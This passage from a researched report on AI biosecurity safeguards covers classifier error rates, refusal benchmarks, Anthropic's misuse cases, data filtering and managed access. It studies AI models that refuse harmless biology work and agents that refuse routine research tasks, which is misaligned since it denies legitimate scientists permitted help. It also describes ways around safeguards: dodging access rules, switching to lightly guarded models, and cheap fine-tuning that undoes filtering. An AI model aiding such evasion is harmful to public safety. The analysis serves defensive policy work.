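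Catching more of the hazardous requests would barely change that percentage. If a classifier caught all 100 but still produced 999 false alarms, only about 9% of the requests it flagged would be hazardous. Lowering the false-alarm rate to the 0.05% that Anthropic reports would reduce the false alarms to about 50, and roughly two-thirds of the flagged requests would then be hazardous.

A second check can achieve a similar reduction, but it will also clear some hazardous requests by mistake. If it cleared 95% of the 999 false alarms and kept 95% of the 95 correct flags, about 50 false alarms and 90 correct flags would remain. The service would then miss ten hazardous requests instead of five.

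By the same arithmetic, a single flag is weak evidence against a user. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, someone who sends 100 harmless requests has about a 63% chance of setting off at least one alarm, assuming the alarms occur at random. A virologist's false alarms wouldn't be random, because the same subject would keep setting off the classifier. A company that suspended everyone with several flags might therefore suspend mostly virologists.

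### A test for both kinds of mistake

BioTIER, which SecureBio published in July 2026, measures how often models refuse hazardous questions and how often they answer harmless ones. Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote its 542 prompts by hand and approved each one by consensus after three rounds of review. They varied the tone, length and directness of the prompts so a model couldn't do well just by reacting to alarming words.

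The prompts fall into three sets, each with a recommendation about who should be able to get an answer.

| Risk set | Prompts | What it covers | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | A narrow group of topics with the highest risk | Only specially vetted people who test safeguards |
| Biomedical DURC (dual-use research of concern) | 149 | Research knowledge with notable potential for misuse | Verified scientists |
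| Related Biology | 144 | Harmless biology, including questions close to dangerous subjects | Everyone |

Marshall and colleagues sent every prompt ten times to each of 52 models from ten developers. If the service blocked a request, they counted it as a refusal. Otherwise, three smaller AI models voted on whether the reply contained what the user had asked for. A useful answer wrapped in warnings counted as an answer, and a reply with only generic information counted as a refusal. The three models agreed about 96% of the time.

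A general user should get a refusal on the first two sets, which together have 398 prompts. Refusal rates ranged from 5.6% to 96.4% across models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the most, letting through the equivalent of about 14 prompts. Seven other versions of Claude Opus and Sonnet also refused more than 90%.

Anthropic's smaller and older models were much more permissive. Claude Haiku 4.5, for instance, refused 41.1%. This pattern fits the company's policy of putting its strongest protections on its most capable models. Newer models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind generally refused far more than their predecessors. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 models refused about 9% to 12%, and its Gemini 3 models mostly refused around half.

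Claude Sonnet 4.6 also refused more harmless prompts than any other model. It answered 76.3% of the 144, refusing about 34, while most of the 52 models answered more than 98%. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* notes that the wrongly refused prompts were mostly close to dangerous subjects, and interprets the refusals as errors of judgement at the boundary rather than a blanket refusal to discuss biology. Ten of the 24 harmless topic areas are deliberately close to that boundary, so the model's refusal rate on this test overstates how often it would refuse an ordinary biology question.

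The best open-weight model in the comparison, OpenAI's gpt-oss 120B, refused 47.1% of the hazardous prompts, and anyone who downloads it can remove those refusals by fine-tuning. Some closed-weight models also refuse far fewer hazardous prompts than the strictest ones. In SecureBio's pre-release test, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of the hazardous prompts and answered 99% of the harmless ones.

An overall score around 65% is hard to interpret. A model that refused every Catastrophe Avoidance prompt and answered every dual-use research prompt would score 62.6% (249 of 398), and that policy would be reasonable for a service used only by verified scientists. But a model that answered a third of the most dangerous questions could get the same score, so a developer should check each set separately before deciding what to fix.

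### Shared gaps and changing scores

One topic area, which SecureBio does not identify publicly, accounted for 42% to 45% of the hazardous prompts that the four strictest models wrongly answered. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt in that area. Using several companies' models to check one another would not have fixed this shared weakness.

In BioTIER, all 52 models reliably refused only ten of the 398 hazardous prompts, so someone refused by a strict model could often get a reply from another. That reply might be wrong, particularly if it came from an older or weaker model, but BioTIER records only whether a model answers.

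Safeguards on a hosted model can also change without a new release. Marshall and colleagues tested four models in spring 2026 and again on 2 July, using the same prompts and marking criteria.

| Model | Hazardous prompts refused, first run | Hazardous prompts refused, July | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% | About 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% | +28 |
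| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% | −15 |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% | −12 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals came from the model itself in the first run, but in July nearly all of them came from the service around it, so Google had probably added or extended an automatic filter. Gemini still answered almost the same share of harmless prompts, which is the study's best evidence that a developer can refuse many more hazardous requests without refusing many more harmless ones.

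It is less clear why GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 became more permissive. Their developers may have relaxed a filter that was blocking too many legitimate users, or weakened it by accident. In either case, a score published at a model's release may no longer be accurate a few weeks later. SecureBio now runs a public tracker and plans to update it as new models come out.

BioTIER has substantial limits. Each test is a direct question in English, with no follow-up and no attempt to get around the safeguards, so a persistent user might get more out of a model than its score suggests. Specialists can also disagree about which questions belong in which set. A developer with access to the prompts could train a model specifically to do well on them, although SecureBio has kept some back to detect this. Several AI companies helped fund the benchmark's development, but Marshall and colleagues say no funder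 influenced its content or saw the paper before submission.

### Reviewing accounts over time

Staff who review an account can consider who the user works for as well as what the user asks. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, the company's investigators pick up concerns from automated tools, colleagues, outside partners or public sources, then examine the activity and try to find out who is behind it. If they find misuse, they ban the accounts and use what they learned to improve the other safeguards. Such reviews require the company to keep some record of what users write, which reduces everyone's privacy.

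In September 2026 Anthropic published five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could also support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that, to the company's knowledge, no business had previously shared such evidence about its own service. All five cases involved people who had got around the rules that bar access from certain countries. The company withheld the names of the countries and institutions, and said it did not claim the scientists intended harm.

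One investigation began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered a virus in ways that might make it more dangerous. The application described civilian researchers, but the work was to take place at a military institute. That combination led staff to look further, and they found a platform that served dozens of life scientists. Anthropic banned the connected accounts, but the operator regained access within days, and Claude later helped edit documents from the same research.

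Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on a virus that might be able to cause a pandemic. Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block such work, so the researcher used only weaker models with lighter safeguards. Anthropic estimates that the help was mainly clerical. Outsiders can't check that estimate, but the case suggests the classifiers kept a trained scientist away from the models that could have helped most.

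In the other three cases, the classifiers let most or all of the work through. In about an hour, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application for virus research, including the main hypothesis and experimental design. The classifier didn't block it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. Two more researchers used Claude to design or redesign toxins, largely for medical purposes. Anthropic had built the classifier to keep novices away from known weapons, but these researchers were experts working on new molecules.

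Anthropic says it banned the scientists in the two toxin cases for breaching its regional rules, so the bans don't show that it had established biological misuse. If they had worked in a country where Claude is available, the company would have had to decide whether the research alone justified a ban.

The five cases are also atypical. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity connected with state institutions it considers adversarial and found about 35 research efforts, most of which were ordinary civilian science.

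### Why intent stayed unknown

Anthropic could read what the scientists wrote to Claude, but it could not see what they did in their laboratories or know what their employers planned to do with the results. The experiments had plausible medical or scientific purposes, but a weapons programme could have described them in the same words. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told The New York Times that nobody had announced a plan to kill people and called the situation "incredibly nuanced", according to Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*.

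That headline is stronger than Anthropic's claim. The CBS News headline, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, is closer to the evidence because it includes the word "possible".

Scientists may not know the full purpose of their own work. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, a Soviet weapons programme with thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. A researcher's honest explanation would therefore not establish what the research was for.

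Anthropic also argues that sophisticated actors hide their intentions, so an innocent-looking conversation isn't reassuring. This is true, but it leaves an honest scientist almost no way to look innocent. Evidence of concealment is also ambiguous. One of the toxin researchers told Claude to keep the identity of certain proteins vague in progress reports, which might have hidden a weapon or protected unpublished results. All five users also had an ordinary reason to disguise themselves, because Anthropic would have blocked them for their location alone.

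The company concludes that a classifier can't both allow the benefits of advanced biology and prevent its harms, and that the company should give its strongest capabilities only to users it has vetted. The cases support the first conclusion well. They give less reason to think vetting would do better, because at least some of these scientists had the backing of credible institutions.

### The cost to legitimate researchers

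Anthropic accepted a very high rate of false alarms when it released Claude Fable 5, one of its most capable models, in 2026. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company deliberately blocked almost all biology requests at first. When the classifier flags a request, Opus 5, which is less capable in biology, answers it instead. Anthropic asks users to report requests that it blocked by mistake.

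The company's alternative was to hold the model back from everyone for weeks or months while it improved the classifier. That is a reasonable defence of a temporary broad block, particularly since Anthropic's tests suggested that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant help. But biologists and their students bore most of the burden of the early release, while programmers and other users got the new model straight away.

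In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts and retrained it. In the company's tests, the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model fell by about 85%. People who ask about symptoms or study biology should notice the biggest improvement. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic has not said how many requests it blocked before or after the change, so we can't tell from the 85% figure how often the classifier is still wrong.

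SecureBio describes over-refusal as a problem with only a minority of models. Results from a different benchmark, by the biology software company LatchBio, are less reassuring for professionals. According to Marshall and colleagues, it tests AI agents on 61 routine research tasks taken from the scientific literature and 46 tasks that conceal a hazard. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* reports that the agents refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. When simply given a task to carry out, the agents refused legitimate research more often than the constructed threats.

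Measured over-refusal can depend heavily on the test. GPT-5.5 answered at least about 98% of BioTIER's harmless prompts, but the service around it blocked 40% of LatchBio's routine tasks. BioTIER's harmless prompts are generally shorter and more conceptual than its hazardous ones, so they resemble a student's questions more than a laboratory's daily work. A low over-refusal rate on BioTIER therefore suggests that the model is usable for students, but provides little evidence that a virologist can use it for laboratory work.

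Marshall and colleagues found that Anthropic's models refuse both conceptual and practical questions more often than other developers' models do. Refusing conceptual questions is harder to justify, because the answers are usually less helpful to someone trying to make a pathogen and more likely to be useful to a student, journalist or policymaker.

Strict safeguards are easiest to defend when they stop a novice from getting practical help with a known pathogen, since few legitimate users need that help from a general chatbot. They are harder to defend in professional biology, because most false alarms affect experts and Anthropic's five cases suggest that a classifier can't reliably identify which experts are dangerous. A developer can avoid that judgement by blocking the whole field, which may be justified for its most capable model but would be hard to justify for every model it sells.

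How much over-refusals hinder legitimate research is mostly unknown. Refusal rates measure blocked requests, not delayed experiments or abandoned projects. A blocked researcher may lose a minute switching to another tool, or may lose an ability that no other tool has. Marshall and colleagues plan to study what information over-refusals withhold and how this hinders legitimate scientists.

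## Safeguards for models trained on biological sequences

Refusal training suits language models, but a biological AI model usually receives only a sequence, which doesn't reveal what the user intends. Chan and colleagues conclude that the methods used to align chatbots transfer poorly to these models.

Checking the output is also harder. A specialist can read a chatbot's answer and judge whether it is dangerous, but can't reliably judge a new protein sequence by reading it, and making the protein to find out could be dangerous. This limits red-teaming, since testers may not recognise a hazardous result.

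Many research groups in many countries produce biological tools, whereas a handful of companies produce the leading language models. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* argues that this makes self-regulation less likely to succeed for biological tools. It also questions rules that apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, because it is unclear how well computing power predicts what a biological tool can do. The post *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* reports that making these models larger has brought only modest or inconsistent gains, and that experts suspect a shortage of data is the reason. A small model trained on the right data could therefore be more worrying than a large one.

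### How many models have safeguards

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, has surveyed biological models twice. Its 2025 survey covered more than 360 models and found safeguards on fewer than 3% of them (Villalobos and Atanasov, *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*). That survey is probably the source of the figure in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which reports safeguards on 3% of 375 tools.

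The newer survey, Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, covers 1,196 models released since about September 2024. It found documented safeguards on 3.2% of them, or about 38. More than half of those 38 are leading language models such as GPT-5.2. Without leading language models, the share falls to 1.4%, or about 17 models.

About 11 of those 17 models had some safety measure added after the main round of training, and about six had dangerous sequences filtered out of their training data. Only one checked requests or outputs while people were using it, which is the most common safeguard on language models. (These counts come from Epoch AI's percentages, and some models have more than one safeguard.)

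Most developers do not restrict access. Epoch AI found that 58% of the models had public code for running them, 46% had public training data, and 23% had downloadable weights. The last figure is low for a field with a reputation for openness, but someone with the code and data could often train a similar model, because most of the models have no more than a few billion parameters.

A language model extracted most of the information in this survey from published papers. Staff checked every entry that reported a safeguard, so the 38 are probably real, but the language model may have missed others, and some developers may not have mentioned theirs. Epoch AI did not assess whether any of the safeguards worked.

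Many biological models don't need safeguards, so the low percentage is less alarming than it looks. The two largest groups in the survey design proteins and small molecules, often for medicines, and a model that predicts whether a drug will bind to its target may offer little to someone who wants to start an outbreak. The number of dangerous models that lack safeguards would be more useful to know. Villalobos and Atanasov found that the most capable models tended to have more safeguards, which is mildly reassuring, but Epoch AI shares its detailed safeguard data only with people who have a legitimate interest.

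### The Global Risk Index

In their Global Risk Index, published in September 2025, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe tried to identify the tools that matter most. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) describes their method. The researchers defined eight categories of tool, such as protein engineering, vaccine design and the prediction of pathogens' properties. They found 890 tools in the scientific literature and added 196 suggested by experts and 45 from targeted searches, for a total of 1,131. They judged that 367 of these might be among the most advanced, and selected 57 that covered a range of tasks, designs and capabilities relevant to misuse.

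They then rated each of the 57 tools on what it could contribute to misuse and on how mature and available it was, and combined the ratings into one score. Availability matters because a powerful tool poses less immediate danger if nobody outside one laboratory can use it. A tool's rating could therefore change if its developer released the weights, even with no change to the tool itself.

The index rated 13 tools Red, for which it recommends action, and 15 Amber, which need case-by-case assessment. The other 29 needed no immediate action. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, several Red tools have capabilities such as predicting which mutations might help a pandemic pathogen escape immunity.

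The Red share of 23% doesn't apply to biological tools in general, because the researchers chose the 57 for being advanced. If none of the tools they left out deserved a Red rating, the share would be about 1% (13 of 1,131). Some of the omitted tools may deserve one, but the comparison suggests that a government could start with a short list and leave most of the field alone.

Developers don't seem to have restricted the riskier tools more than the others. Chan and colleagues report that the index showed no correlation between a tool's capabilities for misuse and its accessibility, and that 47 of the 57 tools (82.5%) had at least one open-source component. A weak correlation could go undetected among only 57 tools, but if developers routinely restricted the riskiest ones, the index would probably have shown some sign of it.

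Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the index does not name the tools it rated. This avoids drawing attention to the most dangerous ones, but it prevents outsiders from checking the ratings or finding out whether the Red tools are among the few with safeguards. The ratings are only a first step, and Zakaria recommends urgently testing the priority tools in more depth, including by red-teaming.

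More than half of the 57 tools had come out in the 18 months before the research, so a fixed list soon goes out of date. RAND is developing a successor, the Risk Index Observatory, that will search for new tools automatically and use a language model to help decide which ones experts should review. RAND will publish summaries and share the details with trusted governments. It also plans a calculator that developers can use to estimate the risk of their tools before release. The calculator will suggest safeguards but won't certify that a tool is safe.

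### Leaving viruses out of the training data

The best-known safeguard for biological models is to leave data on certain viruses out of training. The Arc Institute, which developed Evo 2, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes people, other animals, plants and fungi. It kept the genomes of viruses that infect bacteria so that scientists could still use the model to design those viruses. EvolutionaryScale excluded a large set of viral proteins from the training data for the openly released version of its protein model, ESM3.

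The data exclusion made the open version of ESM3 substantially worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but did little harm to its performance on other tasks. Some of the lost capability would have been useful to vaccine developers. Evo 2's exclusion covers more than the viruses that cause human disease, so it also makes the model less useful to researchers who study viruses of crops or livestock.

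Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) tested Evo 2 with a framework called BioRiskEval in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* and concluded that data filtering alone is weak protection. But nobody had trained a matching version of Evo 2 that included the viruses left out of its training data, so it was impossible to tell how much capability leaving them out had removed.

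### Testing the filter on protein models

In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues, who include researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and SecureBio, published a study comparing protein models trained from scratch on data with and without viral proteins. The models used the design of ESM-2, a family of protein language models that other developers often build on, and had five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

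The researchers compared four filters, each removing everything the previous one did and more. The narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, about 0.11% of the training entries. The second removed proteins from all viruses that infect eukaryotes, and the third removed all viral proteins. The broadest also removed close relatives of viral proteins found in other organisms, for a total of 4.8% of entries.

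They gave the models three kinds of task. In the simplest, called masked language modelling, they hid some of a protein's amino acids (its building blocks) and measured how much probability the model assigned to the correct ones. A model that does well has learned which amino acid sequences are typical of that kind of protein.

The next task was to predict the effects of mutations. Laboratories had already made many altered versions of each protein and measured how well they worked, for example how stable they were. The model ranked the same versions, and the researchers calculated the correlation between its ranking and the laboratory's, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. This task is the closest of the three to a dual-use ability, since someone who wants to improve a protein needs to know which changes will help.

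In the last task, the researchers used the model's internal activity to predict which amino acids far apart on a protein chain touch when the chain folds. They then checked the predictions against known structures. A model that does this well has learned something about how proteins fold, even though it trained only on sequences.

| Task | Model size | Change on viral proteins | Change on other proteins |
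|---|---|---|---|
| Filling in hidden amino acids | 650 million parameters | About 15% less probability on the correct one | Less than 1% |
| Ranking mutations | 3 billion | Correlation lower by 0.124 | Almost none |
| Predicting which parts touch | 3 billion | 2.8 percentage points fewer correct | 0.6 percentage points more correct |

The first row of the table is for the broadest filter, and the other rows are for the filter that removed all viral proteins. The 15% is an average change in probability, converted from the researchers' own unit.

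Filtering had a larger effect on larger models, mainly because the unfiltered models improved so much with size. Between the smallest and largest models, the correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it, so filtering removed 64% of the improvement. On other proteins, the filtered models gained 99% as much as the unfiltered ones. The effect on mutations was statistically significant only in the two largest sizes, so a developer of a very small model may gain little from filtering.

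The effect of filtering varied a lot between viruses. One virus family, on which the unfiltered models were unusually good, accounted for about 78% of the largest model's decline at filling in amino acids. It was also the only family for which the researchers could be confident that filtering had made the largest model worse at ranking mutations. Most of the decline at filling in amino acids came from human viruses that the researchers did not class as pathogens of concern. So the study shows clearly that filtering can remove knowledge of viruses, but it is much weaker evidence that filtering removes knowledge of the viruses that matter most for biosecurity. ESM-2 models are also relatively poor at predicting viral proteins, and filtering might reduce a better model's performance more.

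In the model with 650 million parameters, the broadest filter removed 42 times as much data as the narrow one but had only 1.6 times the effect on viral proteins. A developer concerned mainly with human disease could therefore use the narrow filter, keep most viral data, and still get more than half of the broadest filter's measured effect. However, the broader filter's advantage grew with model size, and the researchers did not train their largest model with the narrow filter.

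### What it costs to restore the knowledge

Fine-tuning restored almost all of the lost performance. For the largest model, the researchers estimate that this took between $47 and $79 of rented computing time. By a standard rule of thumb for estimating training compute, the fine-tuning used less than half a percent of the computing needed to train the model. The cost was similar to the roughly $50 they estimate for undoing the filter on O'Brien and colleagues' language model.

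The cost rose with model size, from about $15 for the model with 650 million parameters. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. That is possible, but the cost would have to rise a lot, since even a hundredfold increase would leave it below $8,000.

The estimate covers only computing, not the work of finding and preparing suitable data. The researchers consider this omission reasonable for protein models because most of the relevant data is public. As with language models, the estimate also assumes that the person doing the work knows how to fine-tune.

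The researchers trained each version only once and tested only one type of model. They also stopped training earlier than the original developers of ESM-2 had, while the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models was still widening, so longer training would probably have increased the effect. A bigger uncertainty is what these scores mean for safety, because no benchmark converts a drop in correlation into a drop in the chance of harm. The researchers did not release their models, the filtered data or the fine-tuning code.

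When the researchers removed only some viruses from the training data, the model with 650 million parameters became worse mainly at those viruses and stayed about as good at the rest. This is encouraging for people who want to control data instead of models, because the model apparently needed data on a viral family to do well on it and could not learn much from related families. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* identifies this kind of generalization as a key question for data policy, because restricting a few datasets would accomplish little if a model could learn the same things from distant organisms. Restrictions would work best on data that laboratories have yet to publish, since they can't withdraw what is already public.

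### Promises by protein designers

Scientists who build and use these models have also made promises about their own conduct. In March 2024, more than 90 protein designers signed *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI for Protein Design*. They committed, among other things, to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow industry standards for biosecurity screening.

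That commitment is useful because it gives DNA suppliers a commercial reason to screen and applies however a scientist produced the design. But the commitments are voluntary and bind only their signatories. Someone planning an attack would not sign, or would break the promise, and could still download the signatories' open models.

### Screening designs before anyone makes them

Another proposal is to check a design while it is still on a computer. The Nuclear Threat Initiative recommended in 2024 that biological design tools screen user inputs and outputs, and flag or reject high-risk designs. It also recommended attaching a digital signature to each design so that others could trace its origin. In *BioFirewall* (August 2026), Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson wrote that they knew of no published system that did all this, and presented a prototype.

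BioFirewall screens plans for editing the human genome, which is only a small part of the problem, and leaves pathogen sequences to DNA suppliers. It checks what DNA a plan would insert and where, the type and size of the edit, and whether future children could inherit it. A DNA supplier sees only the ordered sequence and can't check most of this. BioFirewall then allows the plan, refuses it or sends it to a person for review, and records the decision in a log designed to reveal tampering.

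Ali and colleagues tested the inserted-DNA check using harmless stand-ins for dangerous sequences. Their classifier caught 72% of the stand-ins for toxins and wrongly flagged four of the 362 harmless sequences (about 1.1%). The 72% is uncertain (95% interval 43% to 89%) because many of the sequences resembled one another. The version of BioFirewall they released uses a simpler method instead of this classifier.

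BioFirewall refused none of 288 legitimate plans, but all 288 came from three templates. If each template counts as a single test, the true rate of wrongful refusals could be as high as 63%. If the plans were independent, it would probably be no higher than about 1%. BioFirewall's check on where DNA would be inserted was only slightly better than chance. Given one gene known to cause cancer when inserted DNA disrupts it and one ordinary gene, the check would rate the first as riskier about 60% of the time.

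Ali and colleagues also asked language models to judge the sequences and found their judgments unreliable. BioFirewall's fixed rules gave the same verdict however someone worded the text around a plan, which is an advantage because a screen is of limited use if persuasive wording can change its verdict.

Getting people to use such a screen is the harder problem. A company that hosts a design tool can require screening, but someone who downloads an open tool can run it without the screen. Ali and colleagues also assume that the software sending plans to BioFirewall describes those plans correctly, and they did not test what happens if it doesn't. Design-stage screening therefore looks most promising for hosted services and automated laboratories, where an operator controls the whole process and can refuse to carry out a plan that hasn't passed.

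### When an agent operates the model

When someone uses a biological model through an AI agent, they describe what they want in words to the language model that runs the agent. The language model can refuse the request, and the developer can monitor what the agent does, which are safeguards that biological models lack. But the tests by Lee and colleagues suggest that agents may also make biological models easier to use.

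In July 2026 the Frontier Model Forum warned that agents could reduce the expertise people need and also help experts create more sophisticated designs by coordinating several tools at once. It also said that agents might help users restore abilities that a developer had filtered out, or imitate a restricted tool using published papers and open software. If so, lack of skill would be less of an obstacle to undoing a filter, and Maiwald and colleagues' finding that undoing one takes little computing would matter more.

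Barkan, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting AI Agent Use of Biological Tools*, found that barriers built into a biological tool to allow only human use do not reliably stop today's AI agents. The Forum concludes that safeguards must work together across the language model, the software that turns it into an agent, the biological tool and the service that hosts them. For higher-risk work, it suggests restricting access, requiring extra authorisation, keeping logs and having a person review what the agent does.

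Monitoring an agent also differs from monitoring a chatbot, because the warning signs may be spread across the tools the agent opens, the code it runs and the data it downloads. A classifier that reads one question and one answer may miss them. The Forum therefore wants separate monitoring for agents, and wants language models and biological tools to be tested both together and separately.

These safeguards work only if the agent runs on a language model that its developer controls. A user could instead build an agent from an open-weight model, and an expert may not need an agent at all. Safeguards on hosted agents are therefore most useful against people who need a leading model's help and can't easily replace it.

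Some companies already limit public access to agents that use biological tools, according to NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026). Its interviews also suggest that safeguards on coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex often hinder harmless biology research. Computational biologists now use these agents to write code, fix errors and run design tools, so a refusal can interrupt a whole project. This can happen even when the biological model the project uses has no safeguards and the researcher could have run it by hand.

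## Giving vetted researchers access to sensitive models and data

A company that blocks most biology requests from the public can still serve biologists if it checks who they are. Managed access applies this idea to language models, biological AI models and the data used to train them. OpenAI and Anthropic run such programmes, but nobody appears to have published measurements of how much biological misuse they prevent or how much research they delay.

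### From a risk rating to a revoked account

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), which NTI | bio released in January, contains the most detailed procedure for biological models. A developer first rates a tool's risk by asking how someone might misuse it, for instance to make a pathogen more harmful. The rating goes up if the tool was trained on new laboratory data, can produce working designs unlike anything in nature, or works across many kinds of organism.

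A full assessment would also consider who might misuse the tool and what else they would need, but many developers can't get the expert help this requires. Carter and Butchello studied six organisations that had set up or considered managed access, and found that staff often judged risk case by case with little guidance. Two developers could therefore give similar tools different ratings, and a developer who wants to publish openly has a reason to choose the lower rating.

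The rating then determines who can use the tool and how.

| Risk level | Example | Who may download the full model | Who may use a hosted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | General model of protein or DNA sequences, with no laboratory validation | Identified, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs new versions of one virus used in gene therapy | Identified users with a reason | Identified, legitimate users |
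| 4, high | Learned from genomes of high-risk pathogens, with new laboratory data to validate it | Identified users with a specific project that needs it | Identified users with a reason |

Above the first level, the rules for a hosted version are one step looser than those for a downloadable one, because the host keeps the weights and can monitor use. Hosting can keep some users out, but it can also give access to scientists who lack the computers or programming skills to run a model themselves.

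The level 2 example resembles Evo 2, whose weights anyone can already download. Following the framework would mean vetting people before they download the next such model, a large change for a field used to open release.

To count as identified and legitimate, a user needs a working email address or phone number and a link to a relevant institution or group. A user who must also give a reason would show a government ID or talk to the host by phone or video, and would provide evidence that they are a scientist, such as publications. For the riskiest downloads, the host would also check grant documents, confirm that the institution oversees the project, or contact a colleague who knows about the project. DNA manufacturers ask for even more when an order resembles part of a pathogen.

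Once users have access, the host logs what they do. Even a simple count of queries can reveal unusual behaviour, and the host could ask heavy users for more proof of identity. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that many monitoring methods still need a lot of development.

The host of an online tool can close a user's account if something looks wrong, but the developer of a downloaded model can only rely on the licence, which at levels 3 and 4 would forbid sharing the model.

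### Restricting new pathogen data

Developers such as the Arc Institute have decided for themselves which viruses to leave out of training. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), a proposal in *Science*, calls for common rules that apply before the data reach any developer. Around the 50th anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists discussed precautions for genetic engineering, more than 100 researchers had already endorsed the general aim of data controls, but not the proposal's detailed tiers, which came later.

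Most biological data would stay open under the proposal. The restrictions would cover a "narrow band" of data that materially increases the potential for misuse, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026). The main concern is data that connect a virus's genes to its behaviour, such as how easily it spreads.

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, a companion paper by Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), divides data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs). These don't correspond to laboratory biosafety levels, despite the similar name.

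| Level | What the data could teach a model | Proposed control |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | None, or optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| BDL-2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, such as which species they infect | Accredited identity and a hardware security key |
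| BDL-3 | Traits of viruses that infect people, such as how they spread | Approval of each use, in a secure research environment |
| BDL-4 | What makes a potential pandemic virus more dangerous than its natural form | Screening in advance, in a secure environment with further checks |

In a secure research environment, scientists submit code to run on the data but never receive a copy of the data. Staff check the results before releasing them. OpenSAFELY, in England, lets researchers study health records this way. For the most hazardous pathogen data, the environment would also keep the weights of any model trained there, since someone might be able to extract the data from them. Existing environments weren't built for large AI training runs, so Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to fund a suitable one.

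They also want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules. Scientists would classify their data before collecting them, and a local committee would review the classification by a fixed deadline. Anyone who disagreed could appeal to a separate body. The rules would also bind private companies, whereas many US research rules apply only to institutions that take government money.

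The restrictions would not apply to a pathogen causing a large outbreak, because sharing data quickly saves lives. That exception seems right, but data released in an emergency stay public afterwards.

The evidence for these tiers is still limited. Some members of the team fine-tuned Evo 2 on human viruses that its developers had left out, and it became better at predicting which coronavirus variants escape immunity. This suggests that access to the data matters. But the tiers also rest on the assumption that a model needs laboratory measurements of what a virus does, and Bloomfield and colleagues point out that several models predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If larger models can do this well, restricting the measurements will achieve less.

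### Programmes that companies already run

OpenAI has one programme for biologists who use its main models and another for GPT-Rosalind, a model for life sciences research that it introduced in April 2026. Through Rosalind Biodefense, it also gives selected teams free use of GPT-Rosalind for defensive work such as outbreak modelling and early detection. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* lists Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which builds screening for DNA orders, among the first participants. OpenAI has extended access to public-health and biodefence partners, including Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory.

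Anthropic offers the same underlying model as Claude Fable, which has strict safeguards and is open to anyone, and as Claude Mythos, which has looser safeguards and is mostly for vetted users. Anthropic developed its biology access programme with the US government, and by November 2026 organisations could apply for Mythos through a Life Sciences Verification Program. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research, although in early testing it blocked biology requests about 40% less often than Fable 5.1 did. Better classifiers can therefore let some researchers work without applying for Mythos.

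Google DeepMind lets anyone use a hosted version of AlphaFold 3, and lets people with academic or other noncommercial affiliations download the weights. This tiered access looks like level 2 of NTI's framework, but withholding the weights from commercial users also protects a company's business, so it isn't purely a biosecurity measure.

The clearest measurement of what access tiers do comes from cybersecurity. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten hacking challenges, with five attempts at each, under the safeguards for different tiers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that the safeguards for users without special access blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Four attempts succeeded under the safeguards for defensive work, and 34 succeeded under those for professional attack testers. Tiers can evidently make a large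 difference to what a user can do, so approving the wrong person is a serious mistake. The test doesn't show how often Anthropic makes that mistake.

### CEPI's planned system

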